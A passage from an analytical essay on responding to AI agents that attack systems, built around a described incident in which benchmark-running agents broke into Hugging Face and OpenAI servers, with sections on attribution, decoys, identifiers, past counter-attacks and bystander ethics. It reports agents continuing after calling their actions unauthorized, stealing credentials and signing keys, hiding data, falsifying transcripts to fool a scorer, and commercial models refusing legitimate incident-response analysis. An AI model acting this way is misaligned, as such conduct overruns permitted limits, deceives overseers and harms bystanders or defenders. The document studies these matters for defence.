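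| July 11 | The dataset that carried commands; the screenshot service | Hugging Face's own site; the screenshot company |
| July 12 | The sandbox at Modal | The Modal customer |
| July 13 | The storage account at Organization 1 | The account's owner |
| July 16 | The same sandbox and storage account | The same two bystanders, three days after the intrusion ended |
| July 20 | An OpenAI server | A company whose own network the agents had also broken into |
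| July 21 | OpenAI | A company that had already stopped the test |

A strike would not have reached the agents' operator until a week after the intrusion ended, when there was nothing left to defend at Hugging Face. A strike on OpenAI's package server might also have destroyed the records that later explained the attack.

The sandbox is the target with the strongest case for a strike. Hugging Face describes it as the base for the whole campaign, in a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Disabling it on July 11 might have interrupted the attack, and it appears to have been running nothing more important than a benchmark. But an outside defender could not have known what else it was running. Modal could have identified its customer and stopped that one sandbox without anyone breaking in. The interruption might also have been short. Hugging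 Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes an attacker that switched channels when the defenders blocked one and often returned to earlier leads.

During what it calls a "counter-intervention", Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and based its reconstruction on them. The summary does not specify how it obtained them. If Modal or the customer handed them over, this was ordinary cooperation. If Hugging Face's staff copied them through the open interface, it was closer to hack-back, although copying logs does far less harm than disabling a machine. Being able to run code through an open interface does not clearly imply permission to read what other strangers left behind. A defender in this position should ask the host first, since the host can also preserve the logs.

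### Harm, ownership and intent

Attribution usually means working out who is responsible for an attack. People use the word for three separate questions:

- **Is this conduct harmful?** Hugging Face could answer this from its own logs by July 13.
- **Whose agent is it?** Nobody knew until July 20, including the owner.
- **Did anyone intend the harm?** The detailed evidence came on August 26, when OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports.

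Which of the three answers a defender needs depends on what it plans to do. If it waits for all three, it will act too late, but if it assumes the first answer settles the other two, it will hit the wrong people.

| Counter-action | Must the conduct be harmful? | Must the defender know whose agent it is? | Must anyone have intended the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the session, revoke a credential, or divert the agent to a decoy | Reasonable suspicion is enough | No | No |
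| Ask a host to suspend an account | Yes | Only which host and account | No |
| Call the operator | Reasonable suspicion is enough | Yes | No |
| Stall the agent with planted text | Yes | Preferably, since the owner pays | Only if the aim is to make a guilty owner pay |
| Enter or damage a machine elsewhere | Yes | Yes, and also who owns the machine | Yes, if the owner's guilt is the justification |
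| Countermeasure by a state | Yes, and unlawful | Yes, and a state must be responsible | Depends on which duty the state broke |
| Prosecution for hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least as to the access |

The first row covers everything Hugging Face needed to do in its own network. Knowing who owned the agents would still have been useful, because they kept attacking OpenAI's systems after Hugging Face had shut them out, and on July 19 they gained administrative control of a group of its research servers. If Hugging Face had been able to call OpenAI on July 13, OpenAI might have stopped them six days earlier.

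Intent matters most when the response is punishment. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the CFAA and how this case differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Robert Morris, who released the worm, argued that he had not intended the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law then required only that he had meant to enter the computers. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack test software, but nothing in the published reports suggests they meant the agents to enter Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have a harder case than in 1991.

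The agents' own reasoning makes it harder to say whether anyone intended the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that noted the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. A third then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

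These agents were malfunctioning, not hostile, yet they divided up the work, hid stolen data in encrypted files and waited for one another's signals. The agent that received the order to go resembled a hijacked one, except that its instructions came from another malfunctioning agent. Malfunctioning agents can show skill and planning, so a defender should not treat either as evidence that a criminal is in charge.

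Someone can also be at fault for unintended harm. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the person on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That history is relevant to who should pay for the damage, but Hugging Face's defender would not have needed it to decide what to block on July 11.

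### Why most alarms are false

Even judging whether an agent is harmful is harder than it looks, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose a company receives a million agent sessions in a month, 10 of them hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

The detector catches 9.9 of the 10 hostile sessions on average. It also flags 0.1% of 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. The share of flagged sessions that are hostile is therefore

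9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

This detector would catch 99% of hostile sessions, yet about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false because the base rate, the share of sessions that are hostile, is so low. If 10,000 of the million sessions were hostile, about 91% of the alarms would be correct.

Whether a 1% chance that a flagged session is an attack justifies acting depends on the response. If the company blocks every flagged session for 15 minutes, it interrupts about one harmless session in a thousand and stops nearly all the attacks. If it breaks into the machine behind every flagged session, it enters about 1,000 harmless systems to reach 10 attacking ones.

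A second test can improve the odds considerably. Suppose that the company steers every flagged agent towards a decoy login page with a deliberate flaw. Of the hostile agents, 80% exploit the flaw, and so do 1% of the harmless ones. (These two rates are invented for the example.)

| Stage | Hostile sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
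| Flagged by the detector | 9.9 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| Flagged, then exploited the decoy | 7.9 | about 10 | about 44% |

A quicker way to do this calculation is to multiply the odds. A hostile agent is 80 times as likely as a harmless one to exploit the decoy, so when an agent exploits it, the odds that the agent is hostile rise from about 1:100 to about 80:100, a probability of 44%. The same arithmetic explains why it helps to combine weak warnings, as Hugging Face's software eventually did.

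The multiplication works only if the two tests make their mistakes for different reasons. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false alarms come from security testers the company hired. The detector flags them as attackers, and they exploit decoys as readily as thieves do. About 80 of them would exploit this decoy, along with 9 of the other 900 harmless agents. The hostile share of sessions that fail both tests would then drop from 44% to 8%. The company could remove most of that error by keeping a list of its own tests, which is much cheaper than building a better decoy.

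### What a decoy shows about intent

Pasquini and colleagues, who built the decoy system Mantis, treat exploiting a decoy as a test of intent. The test shows what the agent is prepared to do but not what its owner wanted, because a hijacked agent will exploit the same flaw as a hostile one.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, 10 more of the million sessions come from hijacked or malfunctioning agents that behave exactly like the hostile ones. About 8 hostile agents, 8 hijacked or malfunctioning agents and 10 harmless agents would then fail both tests. A defender would be right 61% of the time if it assumed that an agent failing both tests was acting harmfully, but only 31% of the time if it assumed that the agent's owner was guilty.

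A better decoy would not close that gap. If no harmless agent touched the decoy, the first figure would rise to 100%, but the second would stop at 50%. The remaining doubt is about people, and more evidence of the agent's behaviour would not remove it as long as the two kinds of agent behave alike.

OpenAI's agents would probably have failed such a test. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access and shared them with the others. If Hugging Face had planted a fake credential among them, it could have had a warning the day before the agents broke into its machines. The warning would have justified closer monitoring and a block, but it would not have shown that a respected AI company owned the agents.

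A defender learns more from decoys when it already knows whose agents it is watching. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. If one of its own test agents sets one off, OpenAI can read the agent's reasoning and stop the run. An agent's operator is therefore much better placed than its victim to find out whether the agent is hostile, hijacked or malfunctioning.

Victims can also look, with care, at what the agent takes. The only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets connected with the two benchmarks, which a criminal looking for something to sell would be unlikely to choose. But they also took source code and messaging credentials, as a spy might. Even with the logs, the motive is open to interpretation. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were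 mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

A second clue is how the apparent owner responds to a warning. An innocent company will normally stop its agent, because the agent is doing it no good. But a criminal might also stop the agent for a day and then restart it from another address, so a helpful reply is weak evidence of innocence. The warning is still worth sending, since the agent stops in both cases.

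### Agent identifiers

Several proposals would have agents carry identifiers so that websites could tell who operates them. In the simplest version, an agent attaches its operator's name and a contact address to every request. Anyone can type a false name, so stronger versions add a digital signature. The operator keeps a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The operator's software signs each request with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check that the signer held the private one. A registry can then link each key to a company whose identity somebody has checked.

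With such a system, the insurer could look up the supplier whose agent fetched too many files and call it within minutes. Identifiers would also make the detector's alarms more reliable. Suppose that 900,000 of the harmless sessions in the example carried valid signatures and the hostile ones did not. The same detector would raise only about 100 false alarms among the other 100,000 harmless sessions, so about 9% of the sessions it flagged would be hostile.

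This benefit lasts only until attackers obtain signatures of their own, and the July incident suggests that they would try. At Hugging Face, the agents used real users' leaked credentials. According to noze, they also stole a signing key, which let them create new credentials that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine. They did the same to the package server at OpenAI. Security specialists often recommend credentials that expire quickly, which limits the value of a stolen credential but does not help against an attacker who can use the signing key to make new ones.

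An attacker who takes over a supplier's agent by prompt injection doesn't need to steal the supplier's key, because the agent keeps signing its requests with it. The malicious requests then carry a valid signature, although the supplier is innocent. A malfunctioning agent also signs correctly. An identifier can therefore help the defender contact the agent's owner, but it doesn't establish who is at fault.

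An identifier can also get lost when a request passes through an intermediary. Even if OpenAI had attached one to every request its agents made, it would probably not have reached the victim through the sandbox at Modal or the screenshot service, because the intermediary sends its own request. It would be more useful for each intermediary to identify its users. If Modal's customer had required a login, its records might at least have helped trace the request back one step. Neither the victim nor the agent's operator can secure an open interface like that customer's.

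The lack of an identifier proves very little. Small companies, hobbyists and older software would go without one for years, and a defender that treated every unsigned agent as hostile would again wrongly flag most of its visitors. A defender could sensibly use identifiers to give signed agents a faster route to a human contact when something goes wrong, while blocking harmful conduct in the same way whoever has signed for it.

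### Behavioural signatures

A behavioural signature is a pattern in how an agent works, such as the order of its commands, the way it names files or the method it uses to disguise data. Investigators have long used such patterns to link attacks by the same human group. The agents at Hugging Face left many of these patterns, including the way they cut stolen data into chunks, compressed the chunks and scrambled them with a key that stayed the same throughout the campaign. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the key.

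Signatures of this kind work well for linking two incidents to the same attacker. A similar match solved the July case, although it relied on shared objects rather than style. Both companies had found the same storage account and stolen credentials. Hugging Face's records named an OpenAI server, but a criminal who had taken over the server or wanted to frame its owner could also have left that evidence. The explanation became convincing when OpenAI found matching evidence in its own systems.

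Tracing a pattern of behavior to an owner is much harder. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* notes that, without OpenAI's disclosure, there would have been few of the usual clues, because the attack had no public persona and no team of human operators reusing familiar methods. An agent can also write new tools for each attack, so it may not show some of the habits that identify human groups. Even identifying the model does not reveal the owner, because one model can have millions of users.

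An attacker can also plant a false signature, known as a false flag. Human hackers have done this for years, for example by leaving comments in another language. Agents make it easier because an operator can simply tell its agent to imitate a known group's commands, claim to be a rival company's model and work only during office hours in a particular country. Attackers who run the same publicly available software also leave similar traces, even when they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

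Logs from the agent's side are better evidence, but agents can sometimes falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making the record show a different command from the one that ran. All of the cases they saw were small. The falsifications were aimed at the automatic scorer, and the agents expressed no interest in deceiving human investigators. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. An investigator should still compare an agent's own record with logs from systems that the agent could not change.

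Legitimate security testers are the most common source of misidentification. In July, Hugging Face noticed that the attacking software seemed to be built on a security research framework. This was correct but did little to identify the attacker, since a hired tester, an academic or a criminal who had downloaded the framework could have used it. The attacker turned out to be an AI company running a benchmark. Testers' normal work also resembles an attack, because they search for leaked passwords and exploit flaws. A company can register its own tests in advance, listing the addresses, credentials and hours that the testers will use. The list needs protection, because an intruder who reads it could hide among the testers. It also won't cover a researcher who looks for flaws without asking permission.

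During the investigation, Hugging Face staff first gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the models' safety systems blocked the analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face concluded that those systems could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The blocks delayed its work somewhat, and it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. If a defender had made the same mistake and responded with a counter-intrusion, it would have broken into the victim's computers in the middle of the emergency.

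### When an operator says it was an accident

A hostile operator has a reason to claim that its agent malfunctioned. A company or government that has just stolen another country's source code, for example, could excuse the theft by saying that its agent escaped from a test. Hugging Face's logs could have looked exactly the same if the July models had come from a Chinese company, but Schneier predicts that the result would then have been an international crisis.

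OpenAI's account became more credible because outsiders checked part of it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* had advised readers to treat the first disclosure as marketing until someone independently corroborated it. Wijk and colleagues then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The reasoning they read is consistent with an attempt to cheat on a test.

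Their investigation has limits. OpenAI supplied the records, had the right to remove non-public information from what the investigators published, and was still conducting its own investigation at the time. The investigators did not aim to confirm OpenAI's own report. Even so, their findings are much better evidence about intent than anything a victim could collect from outside, and a company that deliberately sent its agents would find it risky to offer the same access.

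A victim or its government could ask any operator that pleads accident for similar proof. The operator should stop the agent, preserve its logs and let independent people read them. A refusal wouldn't prove guilt, because an innocent company may also want to protect trade secrets or fear a lawsuit. A state's intelligence service would almost certainly refuse, whether or not its agent had malfunctioned. The victim's government may then have to choose a response without knowing whether anyone meant the harm. A response it could defend if the harm turned out to be accidental would be safer.

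## Harm to bystanders

Counter-attacks harmed people other than their targets long before defenders had AI agents. In 2003, a worm written to clean infected computers clogged their networks. In 2014, a seizure aimed at two botnets cut off 1.8 million customers of an innocent company. Since 2021, however, the FBI and its partners have removed malware from thousands of privately owned computers without reporting any damage. These cases help show which precautions protect bystanders and when harming them might be justified.

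### Welchia, a worm against a worm

In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected more than 100,000 Windows computers in a week through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. On August 18 somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. According to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies “Nachi” (aka “Welchia”) Internet Worm*, Welchia would reportedly delete itself on January 1, 2004.

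Most of the harm came from the way Welchia spread. It searched for more computers by sending short test messages to one address after another, and many copies doing this at once could use up a network's capacity. Rowe (2003), writing to a university security mailing list, reported that this had effectively stopped all traffic at Oakland University, which was also coping with a power cut. Welchia's author had apparently meant it to clean up after Blaster, but Symantec said it was preventing administrators from doing so (ITWeb, 2003).

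The US Navy had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm. The Navy planned to install Microsoft's patch that week but was still testing it, since earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia infected the network before then and brought web services on 50,000 computers nearly to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Welchia targeted computers with the flaw that the patch fixed, whether or not they had Blaster, so it could do great harm on a network where there was no Blaster to remove. Its author also could not have known that the Navy had a reason to delay the patch.

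The worm's expiry date seems to have ended more infections than the clean-up did. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the infected computers. After January 1, the worm appeared to remove itself from the rest when they restarted, and traffic returned to normal. This is only one person's estimate. An expiry date of a few days would have spared the networks months of trouble.

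### BrickerBot

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, permanently disabled insecure internet-connected devices so that criminals could not recruit them into botnets. According to ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), a US government alert, BrickerBot logged in with hard-coded passwords, which manufacturers build into devices.

*“BrickerBot” Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service*, by the security company Radware, reports that the attacks' targets matched those of Mirai, a botnet made largely of cameras and routers. The attacks came from a small number of addresses around the world, and most of the devices at those addresses were Ubiquiti network equipment. It seems likely that BrickerBot's author had hijacked that equipment, in which case the attacks used some bystanders' property to destroy that of others.

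Destroying a camera keeps it out of a botnet, but it also harms an owner whose only involvement may have been buying it. The camera may never have attacked anyone. The number of victims is hard to establish because no one can retrieve data remotely from a dead device, and its owner may assume that it wore out.

### The No-IP seizure

No-IP provides dynamic DNS, a service that gives a computer a fixed name even when its numeric internet address changes. Small businesses use it to run servers from ordinary broadband connections. The operators of two botnets also used it, with about 18,000 names between them.

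On June 30, 2014, Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains under a court order. It planned to block requests for the botnets' names and pass on all the others. Microsoft apparently lacked the capacity to do this, according to the digital-rights group EFF, and nearly 5 million legitimate names stopped working, more than 270 for each name the botnets used. No-IP counted 1.8 million affected customers. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, but the last users didn't get their service back for nearly a week, according to *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014).

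The seizure did have benefits. Lemos reports that, according to Microsoft, criminals relying on No-IP had infected over 7.4 million Windows users and taken their data. EFF agrees that the internet was better off without the two botnets. If Microsoft's filter had worked, the seizure could have had the same benefits with much less harm to bystanders.

A judge had approved the seizure at a hearing that No-IP did not know about. Microsoft told the court that it meant to let other names through "if there are any such sub-domains at all". EFF argues that No-IP could have corrected this impression and warned of the volume of traffic. Microsoft wanted secrecy so that the botnets' operators would not move elsewhere. EFF accepts that this may have been a good reason to keep the hearing secret from the operators, but not from No-IP. In the later settlement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP's owner had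 not knowingly been involved with the malware. A court order is therefore weak protection for bystanders when nobody represents them at the hearing.

### Court-authorised removals

In April 2021 the FBI, with a warrant from a court in Texas, removed web shells from hundreds of American servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. Attackers had left these small malicious programs so that they could return to the servers. The FBI used each web shell to send the server a command to delete that web shell and nothing else. It left the owners to repair the software's flaws and remove any other malware, and tried to notify them after the deletion.

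In February 2024, the Justice Department announced an operation on routers much like the devices BrickerBot had attacked. Criminals had installed malware called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers that still had publicly known default passwords, and Russian military intelligence had then taken over the network for spying. The department says the operation used Moobot to copy and delete stolen and malicious files, and changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. Owners could reverse the firewall change once they had secured their routers, whereas BrickerBot's victims lost the use of their devices.

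The removal of PlugX, spying software used by a Chinese state-sponsored group, took longer to prepare. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the infected computers in September 2023, and that French police had taken over the control infrastructure by July 2024. PlugX already contained a command that made it delete the files it had created, stop running and delete itself. According to the Justice Department, the FBI tested the command and determined that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of their files. The FBI then deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine warrants, the last of which expired on January 3, 2025.

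Sekoia also offered the method to other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports 59,475 removal commands sent to 5,539 addresses in ten countries. That is almost eleven commands per address, so the number of addresses is a poor guide to how many machines an operation affects.

### What kept the harm down

| Action | What it reached | What it did | Known harm to bystanders | Who approved it |
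|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | Any Windows computer it could find with the flaw | Removed Blaster, tried to install a patch, restarted the computer | Clogged networks, some of which Blaster had missed | Nobody |
| No-IP seizure, 2014 | Every name in 23 domains | Redirected all requests to Microsoft | Nearly 5 million names out of service, some for almost a week | A judge who heard only Microsoft |
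| BrickerBot, 2017 | Devices with known hard-coded passwords | Disabled them permanently | The loss of each device | Nobody |
| Router clean-up, 2024 | Routers infected with Moobot | Deleted files, blocked remote management | Temporary loss of remote management | A judge |
| PlugX removal, 2024–25 | Computers infected with PlugX | Made the malware delete itself | None reported | Judges, through nine warrants |

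The FBI's narrow command probably did the most to protect bystanders. A computer without PlugX had no software that would run the command, so sending it to the wrong address would have done little harm. Welchia and the No-IP seizure both used methods that reached well beyond the infections they were meant to end.

Testing came next in importance. If Microsoft had first tried its filter on one of the 23 domains, it would probably have discovered that its servers could not handle the load. Welchia's author could not have tested the worm's effect on thousands of networks at once, which is a good reason not to release a program that spreads by itself. In a brief on active cyber defence, the European policy institute interface similarly advises governments to test their tools meticulously, keep every measure as limited as possible, and avoid third parties, above all supply chains and critical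 infrastructure.

The warrants required the FBI to describe its plan to a judge and set an end date for each stage, but they did not give the owners a say. Most owners did not know that PlugX was on their computers, and the FBI informed them through their internet providers. According to The Record, the authorities had permission from August 2024 but were able to delay public disclosure until January. Late notice cannot prevent harm, but it helps owners find out why their computers have started to malfunction.

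The accounts of the successful operations come mostly from the agencies that ran them, and may be missing some harm. An owner whose computer failed in those months might never have connected the failure to the operation. Still, a failure on the scale of No-IP would have been hard to hide.

A hijacked AI agent is harder to clean than a computer infected with PlugX. PlugX is a separate program, so deleting it leaves the owner's software intact. A hijacked agent is itself the owner's software, and the planted instruction may sit in its working memory next to a half-finished job, so an outsider cannot simply delete the instruction. A defender could plant new text telling the agent to drop the planted task and continue its other work, but the agent might drop the wrong task, and a test on one model is weak evidence of how another will respond.

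### Himma on innocent owners

The philosopher Kenneth Himma gives the most careful defence of the owners of hijacked machines in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons* (2004). He starts from two principles that most people and legal systems accept in some form.

Under the Defense Principle, a person may use force against an attack if the force is proportional to the attack, is necessary to repel it or prevent its harm, and is likely to harm only those responsible. Himma gives an example of a response that was not necessary. When someone flooded the World Trade Organization's servers with traffic, the company hosting the servers sent the traffic back at the attacking network, although discarding it would have been enough.

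People usually allow one exception to the rule about responsibility, for innocent attackers. If a man who is plainly insane attacks you, you may defend yourself even though he is innocent. Himma concedes that hijacked machines seem to fit this exception, so their owners' immunity is not complete. The philosopher Michael Otsuka rejects the exception, arguing that an innocent attacker is no more responsible for the attack than a bystander is.

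The comparison with the insane attacker also fits machines badly, because force against him harms the attacker himself, while force against the hospital's computer harms staff and patients who are elsewhere and attacking nobody.

To harm bystanders, a defender needs the Necessity Principle. Himma illustrates it with an attacker who is throwing petrol bombs at a house with a child inside, from the garden of a neighbour who is away. The child's mother may enter the garden to stop him. Himma's general rule is that someone may infringe an innocent person's right only if four conditions hold:

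- the act is reasonably likely to achieve a great moral good
- the good that the right protects is significantly less valuable
- there is no way to achieve the greater good without infringing the right
- the person acting otherwise respects the innocent person's rights

According to Himma, the conditions must be true, and the person acting must also have adequate reason to believe that they are.

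Himma applies this to invasive tracing, in which a victim enters one hijacked machine after another to find the attacker. Himma argues that catching a criminal is worth a minor trespass, and that the police are usually too slow to catch one. But the chance of success falls sharply with every extra machine in the chain, so the victim normally has no good reason to expect the trespass to achieve anything. The victim also can't estimate the chance of a disaster. Himma quotes a security analyst who feared that an attack with forged addresses could lead Amazon to attack eBay, eBay to attack the American tax authority, and so on.

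Himma (2004), in *Targeting the innocent*, extends the evidence requirement to damaging counter-attacks. A victim who cannot reliably predict a counter-attack's effects cannot have adequate reason to think that the good it does will significantly outweigh the harm to innocent people.

The argument is strong, but it depends on facts that could change. Himma says that better tracing technology might make some intrusions permissible, and leaves open what governments may do. AI defenders may well trace attacks faster than people could in 2004, but the attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to expect too much from faster tracing. It ran through several innocent services, and the real operator became known only after it was over. The FBI's PlugX operation came much closer to meeting the evidence requirement, because the FBI had tested what its command would do.

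### Denning and Strawser's air-defence argument

Denning and Strawser are more willing to allow some harm to third parties. They build on Denning's *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense* (2013), which derives the concept of active cyber defence from air defence against aircraft and missiles. Denning wants people to stop equating active defence with hack-back so that they can judge each type of measure separately.

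An innocent owner, unlike an unjust attacker, is not liable to defensive harm. The argument about bystanders therefore rests on weighing the harm done against the harm prevented, and it accepts only unintended harm that is minor, temporary and open to compensation. For example, a crew that shoots down a missile headed for a city may damage a farmer's barn, but few people would say the crew should have let the missile hit the city.

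The comparison with air defence is weakest on what the defender can see. An air-defence crew knows roughly what lies under a missile's path, but the insurer's system has no information about what else the hospital's computer does. A missile also has nobody aboard. A hijacked agent that still works for its owner is more like a hijacked airliner, and Denning and Strawser want people to make the decision when the target is an airliner.

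Himma's position is therefore closer to Denning and Strawser's than it first appears. A defender can meet the conditions of both arguments if the attack is serious, nothing gentler would stop it, and the defender knows that the interruption will be brief and harmless. A defender who knows nothing about the machine cannot meet Himma's conditions, and has no grounds for claiming that the harm will be minor, as Denning and Strawser's argument requires.

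### A hijacked agent with a job to do

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to send claims to the insurer. The same agent orders medicines every night for the chain's 60 branches, and the wholesaler accepts orders until 4 a.m. An attacker plants an instruction in an email, which leads the agent to use its login at the insurer to copy 10,000 other people's claims to the pharmacy's server. The agent then starts forwarding them to the attacker in small batches while it continues to order medicines.

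Nobody at the pharmacy answers the telephone. The insurer's system can block the agent's login, which stops the copying but not the forwarding. It could also make the agent read planted text that stalls it for an hour, or break into the pharmacy's server and delete the agent.

| Measure | Himma's principles | Denning and Strawser's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Block the login | Permitted, since the insurer controls access to its own system | Permitted |
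| Stall the agent for an hour | Permitted only if the insurer has good reason to think that little else depends on it | Permitted if the interruption is minor and the insurer can make good the loss |
| Break in and delete the agent | Not permitted without knowing what else would be lost | Not permitted, because the harm may be neither minor nor temporary |

Used at 1 a.m., the stalling text would delay the orders by an hour and do no harm, but at 3:30 a.m. it would make the chain miss the wholesaler's deadline, and somebody might go without insulin the next day. The insurer does not know that there is a deadline. Under Himma's evidence requirement, it should not use the text at either time. Under Denning and Strawser's test, the answer depends on the time, so the test is little use to a defender who cannot tell which answer applies.

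Both arguments would justify more harm to bystanders if the attack threatened lives. Suppose the agent were about to send false doses to hospital drug pumps and nothing else could stop it in time. The insurer could reasonably accept the risk of a late delivery, even without knowing much about the agent's other work.

The best remedy in the original case is to cut off the agent's access to the stolen claims and leave the ordering alone, but only the pharmacy or its host can do this. That would be almost as narrow as the PlugX command. The insurer could prepare by asking every company whose agents have a login what else those agents do and how to pause them. It would then have the evidence that Himma asks for. Without such preparation, a private defender should probably keep to the measures in the first row of the table. *From Defence to Offence* (2020) similarly allows private security firms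 to take defensive measures but not offensive ones.

Lin (2016), in *Ethics of Hacking Back*, presents the opposing argument without endorsing it. If someone has been coerced into committing an armed robbery, the police may use force to stop them without first establishing whether they are guilty. A defender might likewise act against a hijacked machine without knowing who is behind it. Lin admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a cyber attack may be over before the defender responds. Pursuing the attacker is then more like shooting at a robber who is running away.

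Lin also considers treating hijacked machines as a public-health problem. On this view, pushing a security patch onto an infected computer resembles treating a patient by force to stop an epidemic, and any damage hardly counts because nobody should be using an infected machine. The pharmacy's agent is a counterexample, since 60 branches depend on it while it is hijacked. The public-health view would also justify acting against every infected machine, even those that have attacked nobody. Welchia acted in roughly this way and disrupted the Navy's network.

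Innocent AI agents now get through organisations' defences by accident, as a legitimate agent did on a small scale when it used a planted key in Ghifiardi's trial. This weakens one of Lin's assumptions. A booby trap in a house might injure a lost child, but Lin thought an organisation could presume that its cyber intruders were unfriendly, because innocent visitors would not get through its defences by accident.

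### Careless owners

An expert quoted in Computerwoche's *Does 'stand your cyberground' stand a chance?* argues that the owners of hijacked machines seem in most cases to have been negligent, which makes them at least partially responsible for the attack. Lin raises the same possibility, since malware is now a well-known risk, but notes that it is in tension with the complaint that critics of hack-back blame the victim.

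The past cases suggest that carelessness is less common, or at least less clear, than this implies. The owners of the Moobot routers could have changed the default passwords, so they bear some blame. BrickerBot's victims often could not, because the passwords were hard-coded, and the fault lay mainly with the manufacturers. The Navy left a known flaw open because it was testing the patch, as a careful organisation does. An outsider scanning these networks would have found similarly easy access in each case.

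A victim is also a poor judge of what others should have done. In its case against No-IP, Microsoft argued that No-IP had been negligent, partly because it did not require users' real names and list them in a public database. EFF replied that the law required no such thing and that publishing the names would have been among the worst practices.

Standards for agents are even less settled. A successful prompt injection is weak evidence of negligence, because a determined attacker can defeat even the most resistant models. An owner is easier to blame for giving an agent far more access than its work required, or for letting anyone on the internet run code in a sandbox, as Modal's customer did. An owner who ignores a clear warning has the weakest excuse. If the insurer had warned the pharmacy a week earlier that its agent was misbehaving, and the pharmacy had done nothing, it would have little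 basis to complain about a short interruption.

Even then, an owner's negligence should affect who pays for the damage more than it affects what a defender may do. Someone who leaves a car unlocked may deserve a smaller insurance payment after a thief uses it in a robbery, but the robbery's victim doesn't gain a right to burn the car. The pharmacy's carelessness also doesn't affect the claims of its customers, who had no part in securing the agent. A defender deciding within seconds should therefore assume every owner was careful, and leave fault to whoever later decides who pays.

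### What compensation can repair

Compensation works when the victim knows who caused the harm, can show what it cost, and has lost something that money can make up for. Money can easily make up for a destroyed camera, lost sales, or the hours staff spend restoring a system. But Welchia and BrickerBot were released anonymously, so their victims had nobody to claim compensation from.

Many of No-IP's customers had little prospect of compensation, even though Microsoft was a known company with plenty of money. In comments under No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover*, one customer wrote of losing money every day the service was down, and another asked how the settlement between the two companies helped customers who had lost income. If each of the 1.8 million customers had lost $10, the total would have been $18 million, but hardly any would have found it worthwhile to hire a lawyer. A defender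 whose measures could slightly harm many people should offer them a simple way to claim compensation, because few are likely to sue.

Compensation cannot undo some harms, such as a patient missing a dose of insulin, a small firm losing the only copy of its records, or a defender copying private files from a bystander's computer. Himma is also concerned about trust between businesses, which may suffer even if nothing breaks, since a company that finds a competitor's tracing software on its servers will wonder what else the competitor looked at.

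A law could permit active defence on condition that the defender pays for any damage to third parties. This would give defenders a reason to be careful, and it would be fairer than making the owner of a hijacked machine pay. The rule would protect bystanders less well if a rich company decided that shutting down a small one was worth the price. Denning and Strawser's limits help because they require the harm to be minor and temporary as well as possible to compensate. Owners cannot claim compensation unless they know what happened, so the defender should also tell the people it has affected, as the FBI did through their internet providers.

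## Weighing the harm before acting

A defender has to apply the legal and moral limits on its actions in one decision, often within seconds. An organisation that leaves this decision to software must first turn the limits into steps the software can follow, and settle most of the difficult points before any alarm goes off.

### From alarm to action

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Rule out every measure and target that the law or the organisation's own policy forbids.
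2. List the measures that remain, including doing nothing.
3. Estimate what each one would prevent and whom it would harm.
4. Choose the least harmful measure that is enough to stop the threat.
5. Check that it is working, and end it when the threat ends.

The exclusions come first because otherwise a large enough theft could seem to justify breaking into a hospital. A government must also tell its defender which of the three legal tests of proportionality applies.

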